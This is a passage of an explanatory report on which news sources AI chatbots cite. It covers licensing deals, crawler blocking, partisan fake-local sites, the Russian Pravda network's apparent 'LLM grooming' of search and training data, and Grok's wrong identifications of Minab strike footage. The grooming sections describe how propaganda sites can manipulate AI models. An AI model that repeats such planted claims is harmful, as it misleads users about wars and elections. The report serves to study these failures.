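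The state-control label is the part of the benchmark most open to dispute. It applies to RT, the Chinese outlets CGTN and Xinhua, and Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. The BBC, NPR, PBS and Germany's Deutsche Welle are exempt as publicly funded but editorially independent. Funding a newsroom differs from controlling it, but classifying each broadcaster takes judgment, and all four exempt examples are Western. Al Jazeera describes itself as independent, and the ratings that Yang used class it as high quality. Citing it would therefore improve a model's record in Yang's study and harm it in this benchmark.

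Government websites that publish official records do not receive the label either, because they are not media organisations. A model could therefore lose points for citing Al Jazeera's reporting on a war but not for citing the official records of a government fighting in it. If developers trained their models to score well on NewsBench, this labelling rule would affect which accounts of the war users received.

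## Publishers' licences and blocked crawlers

Publishers partly decide which journalism an AI assistant can read. They can use robots.txt to block its crawlers, or sell the developer a licence to use their articles. Britain's most popular news outlet, the BBC, blocks AI crawlers, while the Guardian has a contract with OpenAI.

### A hundred British news queries

The best-known British test is IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026), a report from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. In October and November 2025, its researchers put 100 news queries, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. On average, 34% of a tool's links to journalism went to a single outlet. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, and the think tank's press release, IPPR's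 *Revealed* (2026), give the figures for each tool:

| Tool | Top outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 58% |

ChatGPT rarely cited large newspapers on the political right. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of its answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. IPPR calls the test a "small-scale experiment", and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries.

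The BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT and Gemini. For ChatGPT, the cause is fairly clear. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respected the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to have their content used in ChatGPT's answers.

At the time, a publisher could keep its pages out of Google's Gemini and stay in Google Search, but could not leave AI Overviews without losing visibility in search (British regulators have since moved to change this). The BBC received 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, more than any other outlet, and none in Gemini. The products differ in other ways, but ranking alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The BBC's exclusion from Gemini was not permanent or complete, since Gemini models occasionally cited it in the February 2026 test on BBC news.

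Perplexity cited the BBC heavily even though the BBC had blocked it. A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and the internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to evade such files. Perplexity told Tobitt that it respects robots.txt but also uses other companies' crawlers, and that it had changed its agreements so that those crawlers would respect the files too. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity in June 2025.

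### Do licences lead to citations?

The think tank IPPR says that AI tools "pay for and prioritise some outlets". In its data, the Guardian had a licence with OpenAI and ranked first on ChatGPT, but the data do not establish that the licence caused the ranking. The Guardian had an even larger share of news links on Gemini, which OpenAI's contract does not cover. The BBC's absence from both tools also left more room for other big outlets. Elsewhere, IPPR is more careful and warns of what would follow "if" licensed publications appeared more prominently.

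Reuters is a counterexample. It was ChatGPT's second most common source in the British test, and in Yang's data from spring 2025, OpenAI's models cited it almost twice as often as the Associated Press, which had a deal with OpenAI. Reuters had licensed content to Microsoft and Meta but, according to the American journalism institute Poynter (2024), had no deal with OpenAI in November 2024.

Licensed publishers also do well in several other counts. Poynter reports that 68 of the first 100 links in one journalist's searches on 1 November 2024 went to OpenAI's partners. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell marketing tools, analysed 129.3 million AI citations from June 2026. They found that on ChatGPT, cited news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from other publishers.

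However, the gap across all seven AI platforms was 46%. If the deals caused the gap, it should be much smaller on platforms that OpenAI does not run. The all-platform figure cannot show whether it is, because it includes ChatGPT, which accounts for 57.9% of these publishers' citations, according to the press release in WBOC's *Press Ranger and OtterlyAI Release Study*. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* suggests the simpler explanation that OpenAI signed deals with outlets that were already prominent. Seven of the ten most-cited news sites across all the platforms in that study were OpenAI partners.

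A better test would follow the same publishers before and after they signed licences, alongside similar publishers that did not sign, but none of these studies did that.

A licence could still affect what users see. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that these agreements often let AI companies train on paywalled articles. Press Gazette reports that OpenAI's deals give it access to current journalism and give partners large feature boxes in some answers. OpenAI has signed about 40 deals, mostly with big English-language publishers. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* says such deals are out of reach for most publishers, including local ones. Any advantage from licences would therefore go mainly to large publishers.

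### AI tools and other routes to the news

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a media scholar, used the British results to ask whether AI tools concentrate attention more than older routes to the news. He calculated the concentration index (HHI) on the scale regulators use, which runs to 10,000 because it squares percentages instead of fractions. The top outlet accounts for much of each total. The BBC's 41% of news links in AI Overviews adds 1,681 points (41²), and the Guardian's 27% on ChatGPT adds 729.

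Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* finds all four tools far more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, search, news aggregators or social media. Nielsen adds that a French study using a different method found a level of about 2,000, his threshold for a highly concentrated market. He warns that his comparison with older routes is not like for like, because the figures for those routes come mostly from tracking what British people read in 2017, while the AI figures count links in answers to invented queries.

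The AI tools look less unusual against a more recent benchmark. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) estimates that the BBC receives 40% of visits to British news sites whose owners could be identified, and that the HHI for British news owners is 1,877. The BBC's share of links in AI Overviews is almost the same as its share of visits.

Across 76 countries, Carragher found that AI citations were usually more concentrated than readers' visits. The median ratio of citation HHI to visit HHI ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Some of this is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few links, and the questions were in English. The outlets cited by different AI systems were also more similar to each other (a median rank correlation of 0.65) than to the outlets readers visited (0.51). This could be partly because some publishers block several AI companies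 at once, but similar training or search indexes could have the same effect.

### Canadian reporting without a licence

When the Canadian audit appeared in March 2026, no Canadian news organisation had a licensing deal comparable to the American and British ones, and the largest publishers were suing OpenAI. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found in two tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that these publishers' reporting still reached AI answers.

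The larger test used 2,267 Canadian stories with search switched off. Models showed at least some knowledge of the events in 74% of answers about stories from before their training cutoffs, and 92% of those answers credited no source, even vaguely. A model without search has no record of where it learned a fact, so this result is weak evidence of how well search tools credit publishers.

For the second test, the researchers switched search on and asked about the subjects of 140 articles from seven outlets, without naming the outlet or requesting sources. All the articles were newer than the models' training data.

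| Model | Answers covering the article's distinctive reporting | Answers linking to a Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% |

"Covering" mostly meant paraphrasing part of the article. Only 1.6% of answers reproduced passages word for word. The models named some Canadian source in the text of 28% of answers, but named the outlet that published the article in 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the model. A model that had read another outlet's version would have been right not to name the first outlet, so not every omission is a failure of attribution.

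Models named the outlet more often under the best conditions, from 74% of the time for Grok to 97% for Claude, but in those conditions the question itself named the outlet and asked for sources. Bridgman and Owen argue from these results that developers could easily fix the problem, though a model could score just by repeating the name in the question.

Paywalls made little difference to what the answers covered. Answers included distinctive reporting from paywalled outlets 64% of the time and from free ones 70% of the time, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The models could usually find the same facts on a free site. When the researchers asked the Claude app about a cancelled development at a Toronto shopping centre, it credited facts from the Toronto Star's report to Toronto Life, a free secondary source. In other cases, models cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages.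 The researchers could not determine whether the search tool had got past the paywall or found a copy elsewhere.

### Local questions and official answers

Local news has fewer free substitutes. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports on a British study that used 30,000 prompts about crime, planning, council decisions and other subjects in 100 towns and cities. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news sources for 0.9%. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among its 20 most cited news sources. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to crime questions.

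Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%. The 21.2% and the 0.9% must count different things, and without knowing what each one counts, it would be unwise to quote the 0.9% as the share of answers that use a local paper. The company behind the study, Searchable, specialises in making clients visible in AI search, so it benefits if publishers worry about being invisible.

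A council website may also be the best source for what the council decided, but it is a poor one for what residents or the opposition thought of the decision. The same applies to the ferry operator's statement about the storm warning.

Blocked crawlers could explain part of the pattern. Sadana, a Norwegian IT architect, checked the robots.txt files of 24 local and regional newspapers for a 2026 opinion piece, *KI-søket finner kommunens meldinger, men ikke lokalavisens*. Twenty-two blocked the crawler behind ChatGPT's search, while 20 of 21 municipal websites allowed it. OpenAI says that sites that block the crawler can still appear as links, and that robots.txt rules may not apply when a user's request prompts ChatGPT to fetch a page. Sadana checked each newspaper once and says the sample is not representative. The British study did not report which papers blocked ChatGPT, so the explanation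 remains untested there.

### Reliable sites block more often

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on blocking. It tracks 8,082 news and media sites, most of them rated for an American audience, from 2022 to the end of 2025. It counts only blocks on crawlers that fetch pages for search or for users, plus blocks through one Google control that covers both training and search. By December 2025, 2,613 sites had at some point blocked ChatGPT and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok.

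Sites with a high rating for factual reporting made up 54.5% of the sample and 85 to 97% of the sites blocking each AI system. Those percentages imply that, among ChatGPT's 2,613 sites, 50 to 58% of the highly rated ones had blocked it, compared with 2 to 11% of the rest. As more sites blocked ChatGPT and Perplexity, those still open to them became less factual and more right-leaning on average.

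The AI systems nevertheless sent readers to more reliable sites than ordinary search did. On a scale where 0 is the most factual and 10 the least, the sites readers reached through the AI systems averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. Evidently the systems or their users were selecting the more reliable sites from those still available.

A block harms an answer less when more outlets have the story. If half of all reliable outlets block a crawler, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n outlets is open to it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. For the ferry's death toll, which five outlets might report, that is 97%. For a local paper's exclusive on the operator's safety record, it is 50%, and at the Norwegian papers' rate of blocking it would be about 8%. But a newspaper group may block crawlers from all its titles at once, which would lower the 97% figure.

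### The publishers' dilemma

Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers. An AI answer can replace a visit to their site, and giving articles away weakens their position when they negotiate a licence. Sadana, who wants newspapers to let crawlers in, accepts that doing so without an agreement means giving away the most expensive thing they produce.

Publishers that block crawlers also lose readers. Zhou and colleagues compared sites that blocked Perplexity at different times with sites that had not blocked it, and found that blocking reduced a site's clicks from Perplexity by 46 to 48%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this the strongest causal evidence on access rules. The study measured clicks, though, and a site can lose clicks without losing as many citations. When large publishers blocked Perplexity, most of the clicks they lost went to other large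 publishers that had not, so a publisher that blocks alone may mainly help its competitors.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers blocked AI crawlers from mid-2023 onward, and that total weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a block. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar but less certain fall, and some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. The data end in May 2024, when AI tools sent publishers few readers, so the size of the effect today could be quite different.

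The main argument for publishers negotiating together is that a single publisher has little bargaining power if an AI company can get the same facts from other publishers. IPPR wants the British government to support collective licences that include smaller publishers. The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, wants the government to rule out a new copyright exception for AI companies. OpenAI says ChatGPT already draws on a broad range of public sources, links to them and respects publishers' decisions to stay out.

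Sadana proposes that Norwegian newspapers admit search crawlers under a joint agreement, with AI companies recording every article they fetch. The companies would pay a fixed sum, and the records would determine each newspaper's share. He rejects a fee per article because it would give the companies a reason to consult fewer sources.

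## Partisan local-news sites and state propaganda in search results

Many newspapers block AI crawlers, but people who run sites meant to persuade have good reason to allow them. Some of these sites look like local newspapers and promote American candidates. Others republish the claims of a government at war. Both kinds can reach models through ordinary search, and researchers disagree about how much they affect the models' answers.

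### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Critics call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler for ground beef. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) applies the term to sites that present themselves as neutral local news but have ties to partisan groups or hostile governments. The company counted 1,265 of them in June 2024, more than the number of daily local newspapers in the United States. The label covers organisations as different as Metric Media, Courier Newsroom, States Newsroom and a Russian network of invented newspapers, all of which were on NewsGuard's list according to Audacy's *Fake news outlets now outnumber real news outlets online*. Any count of citations to such sites therefore depends on which ones NewsGuard includes.

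On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
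| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, and Copilot and Claude differ by one. The gap between ChatGPT (17 answers) and Grok (7) is probably not due to chance alone.

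These rates don't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose the sites first. In the Senate study, which addressed a broader question, GPT relied heavily on government sites.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the difference may reflect supply rather than bias in the search tools. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides.

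The reported figures don't measure whether the answers were wrong, and a partisan site can get its facts right. The more likely harm is omission, as with the accurate but one-sided documents in the laboratory tests. Readers also can't allow for a slant they don't know about. In Alaska, a group called American Independent Media is behind the Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported these connections, is unrelated to the Alaska Independent, but a voter who saw either name in an answer could easily confuse the two.

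An NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), illustrates how such a site might shape an answer. Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying that he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. The security firm VisionHeight identified a group of 37 sites, ten of which, including the Beacon, each promote one Democrat in a competitive race. NPR could not find out who runs them. McCann did not respond to NPR's questions, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement.

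ChatGPT cited the ten sites in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). A site that publishes many stories about one candidate's policies will make his plans look more detailed than those of a rival without such a site. McCann may have had the most detailed plan anyway, and NPR did not test what ChatGPT would have said without the Beacon.

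Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Both companies' crawlers could in principle reach the pages, so ChatGPT's answers didn't have to include them. The difference could come from the index, the ranking or the model's choice among the results.

### The Pravda network

Russia has also used fake local newspapers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created a network of 167 such sites. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

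The Pravda network, which is separate from the older site Pravda.ru, republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original. It publishes in dozens of languages on about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. The French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

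Hardly anyone reads these sites. One of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The low traffic led the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, to suspect that the network was writing for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The term covers two routes by which false articles could reach a model. They could enter the text on which developers train future models, or they could turn up when a current model searches the web. Only the second route depends on the search tool, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the model's final answers alone.

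NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a "malign actor" who wanted to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% did neither.

Some chatbots clearly drew on Pravda. One was asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, though the platform had never been available in Ukraine. The chatbot explained his supposed reasons and cited three Pravda articles.

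Only 56 of the audit's 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which could explain many of the 95. The other chatbots may have found the same claims elsewhere, since Pravda copies everything it publishes. The audit therefore shows that chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had spread, but not that Pravda was usually the cause.

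NewsGuard's May 2025 follow-up, *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), reports that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now with links to other propaganda sites. Pravda's material can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts.

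### The academic reply

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), at the universities of Manchester and Bern, found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited Pravda. Nearly all of the answers that cited Pravda disputed the claim, and only four used it to support a falsehood.

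In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report that the 34 answers citing Pravda came from five of the 13 questions. Copilot gave 28 of these answers and Grok gave six. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times it answered each of three questions, including whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

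Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids rather than successful grooming. Mainstream outlets had covered the broad claims thoroughly but not the obscure ones.

This explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those errors may have come from other websites or from the model itself. Alyukov and colleagues did not test either possibility and describe their study as preliminary.

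The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, also blames data voids and says that chatbots do well on widely covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. Data voids and manipulation can also occur together. Russian state media invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in an air strike. Reliable outlets had no reason to write about a man who did not exist, so at first the false story was the only coverage of him. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they argue that Pravda copies too indiscriminately to be doing so.

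A data void can also arise when a language has fewer reliable pages, as Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages do. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in these languages.

### Why the rates differ so much

A third study, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted citations of any source attributed to the Russian state. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited such a source, but the full set contained only two links to Pravda.

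| Study | Prompts | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | False claim repeated | 33.6% |
| NewsGuard | The same | Link to a false Pravda story | 12.4% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | False claim supported | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | Any link to Pravda | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war, from neutral to malicious | Any Russian state source | 18% |

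The first two studies found fairly close rates of links to Pravda, at 12.4% and 8%. Their rates of repeated falsehoods differ far more, and their methods explain much of that gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a malign actor, while Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested a yes or no answer. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues did not.

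The scoring differed too. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules only partly support this. Under those rules, an answer that classifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as a failure.

Maristany de las Casas's results show how much the wording matters. Neutral questions led to Russian state sources in 11% of answers, questions biased towards Russia in 18%, and malicious ones in 24%. He used equal numbers of each. If 90% of real questions were neutral and 5% were of each other kind, the overall rate would be:

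0.90 × 11% + 0.05 × 18% + 0.05 × 24% = 12%

The rate would fall by a third with the same chatbots. The prompts differed in substance as well as tone. The neutral question about refugees asked how European states supported them, while the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A search tool that looks for what the user requested will find different pages for each question.

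The effect of prompt wording varied by chatbot. ChatGPT cited Russian state sources almost three times as often for malicious prompts as for neutral ones, while Grok cited roughly the same number for each. Grok also quoted X posts by pro-Russian influencers, which the study did not count as state sources.

The obscure questions can be realistic. Few people would spontaneously ask about biological laboratories in Armenia, but somebody who has just seen the rumour might. The risk to users may therefore be low overall but much higher for people checking a fresh rumour.

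Later retests of the same prompts are hard to interpret. UTS (2025) describes an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims from NewsGuard's tests and linked to fact-checkers. By then the claims were widely known, and the companies had had months to fix the chatbots' answers.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Those studies did not show whether people would have done better with an ordinary search engine. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the results. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Unlike NewsGuard's 2025 audit, the test had no malign prompts.

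The researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. They also examined the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots said the premise was wrong.

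NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. A search engine could therefore pass with one good link, even if most people would have clicked on a different one. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. Including Yandex may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans, who use Google.

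The AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked the stories in a majority of cases, but less often than the chatbots, and they failed to challenge them more often than the ordinary results did. The products varied widely:

- Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories.
- DuckDuckGo's summaries came between Google's and Bing's.
- Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed to debunk most of the stories.

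Bing's result is therefore based on fewer than 15 summaries. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that such questions are rare. Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed questions after NPR shared them, which is another reason to distrust retests.

Some chatbot answers fell between success and failure. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer said there was no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, and NPR did not count it as a debunk.

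### Why a model can correct poor sources

NPR found that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. The chatbots' better performance must therefore have come mostly from how they used those pages, or from other pages they found, rather than from avoiding propaganda.

Models may recognise who is making a claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Readers given a list of links have to make that judgement themselves. OpenAI also instructs its models to favour reliable sources and the positions with the strongest evidence.

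A chatbot can also search more widely than most people would. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR of a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found and summarised that source. He also found that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improved the answer.

Fact-checks probably also helped, since NewsGuard had written one for every story in the test. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. That help would not be available in the first hours of a story.

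Models can only partly compensate for poor sources. Wack's working paper found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or good sources on those stories may have been hard to find.

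The weaker results for AI summaries suggest that access to a search index is not enough to produce good results. Gemini and AI Overviews both use Google Search, but a chatbot may run more searches or use a stronger model. NPR did not test these explanations separately.

### Source labels and the company that sells them

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would label the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite with NewsGuard's ratings. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state agency TASS, for example, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100. Chatbot users without the extension do not see these ratings.

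The company has further reasons to publicise chatbots' failures. It sells AI developers FAILSafe, a service that supplies debunks of false claims, and in June it launched a rival chatbot for $6 a month. NewsGuard (2026) says this chatbot draws only on 12,000 sources that the company rates as reliable, and that publishers receive half the revenue. In the launch announcement, the company says leading models spread false claims 35% of the time on controversial topics, but it does not say what kinds of prompts produced that figure.

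This interest is a reason to check NewsGuard's methods, but it does not make the results wrong. The chatbots NewsGuard competes with did well in its test with NPR, although NPR did the scoring. No outside organisation has checked the election audit in this way.

Labels would address the clearest failing that audit found, the lack of any warning about who was behind a site. But they appear only after the model has written its answer, so they cannot restore an argument that the answer left out. They also apply to sites rather than claims. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site that had republished an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and a label for RT's own site would not have flagged it.

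New sites are also a problem. The Alaska Independent registered its web address only five months before the election, and the Pravda network keeps adding domains. Limiting a chatbot to approved sources avoids this problem but would also exclude an honest local paper that opened last month.

Developers could instead have the model look into an unfamiliar site before relying on it and tell the user what it finds. Sometimes the model won't be able to find out who owns the site, as NPR couldn't with the Kalamazoo Beacon. But a model that read the Beacon's 16 stories could have told the voter that all were about the same candidate.

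## Grok and the Minab school strike

Fact-checks already existed for every false story in NPR's test of chatbots, but the events were only hours old when X users asked Grok about the war in Iran on 28 February 2026. A missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab at about 11:20 local time (07:50 UTC) that day, the first of the American and Israeli attack. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

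For days, nobody could say publicly who had fired the missile, and false claims spread. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school* describes an X post from the day of the strike that blamed a failed Iranian rocket and drew over 1.4 million views. The photograph used to support this claim showed snow-capped mountains near Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away. The next day, posts on X falsely said that Iran had confessed, as *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) explains. Later investigations pointed to American forces, and *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) attributes the strike to a US missile.

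The origin of a widely shared video of the damaged school was much easier to establish. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) ran screenshots through Google, Bing and Yandex, and found that the video had first appeared on 28 February. Comparing the trees and the building's outline with satellite images took about 30 minutes, and a match that someone had posted on Telegram helped confirm the location. Two other researchers independently arrived at the same coordinates.

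Many X users asked Grok instead. They can tag it under any post, and it replies publicly, usually within seconds. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, reports 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million.

### Three locations for one video

The fullest record of Grok's answers is *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. One user asked Grok for the precise time and place of the video, and Grok replied that it showed Peshawar, Pakistan, after the Taliban attack on a school there in December 2014. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. A user pointed this out, and Grok answered that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car "all match exactly". It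 added that there had been no strike on an Iranian school.

Grok told other users that the video came from Kabul, where an attack on the Sayed al-Shuhada school killed dozens of girls in May 2021. It discounted the news from Minab, saying that only Iranian state media had reported the strike. Caution about state media usually helps a chatbot, as it did with Russian and Chinese propaganda, but here the state media were right that a strike had happened.

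A third group of users got the correct answer. In one Spanish reply, Grok said the image showed that day's bombing in Minab and cited the Spanish news agency EFE and the Iranian state broadcaster.

Chandra places the correct answer last and dates all three to 1 March, but the posts embedded in the article for the Peshawar and Minab answers are dated 28 February. Time zones could explain the discrepancy, because an evening post in Europe falls after midnight in India. The discrepancy also means that Grok may not have moved steadily from wrong answers to right ones.

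Other evidence suggests that Grok gave right and wrong answers during the same period. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* links to five replies in which Grok referred to findings on the school by Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checker. X's post numbers, which encode the time of posting, show that the earliest reply went up at 23:17 UTC on 28 February, about 15 hours after the missile hit. By then, at least some users were getting an answer backed by a professional fact-check.

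The Spanish public broadcaster RTVE found that Grok repeated its wrong answer about Kabul "for hours" and called media reports a hoax, according to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Users then cited Grok's wrong answers to attack news organisations that had reported accurately, and accused RTVE of publishing a fake image. Journalists at EFE protested after Grok called the agency's video an old clip from Kabul. Ara's *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), a newspaper column, says that Grok's correction did not spread as the error had. In Germany, Grok's wrong answer about Peshawar contributed to a claim that the broadcaster ZDF had shown old footage. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists a rebuttal from 5 March, five days after the strike.

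Journalists found these replies by looking for errors, and their reports don't include a count of how many of Grok's answers about the school were right, so the replies are a poor guide to its usual accuracy. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that, on a broader set of posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

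### The photograph of the graves

The same confusion arose over an aerial photograph of bulldozers digging rows of graves for the victims. Reuters published it on 2 March with a caption placing it in Minab, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted it on X. On 3 March, an Indian lawyer and influencer told a politician who had shared the picture that it showed Indonesia during Covid. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* reports that his post drew more than 600,000 views. The site compared a related photograph from the Iranian embassy in India with images on Google Maps and confirmed that the graves were in Minab's cemetery.

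When users asked about the graves, Grok said in some replies that they were in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave a different explanation in others. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* records both answers but does not date them. The influencer may have misled Grok or got the idea from it. Both could also have drawn on the widely published pictures of Indonesian cemeteries during the pandemic.

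### Did posts on X cause the errors?

Grok could have read false posts in the thread where a user tagged it or found them by searching X. It could also have misidentified the images without reading any false posts.

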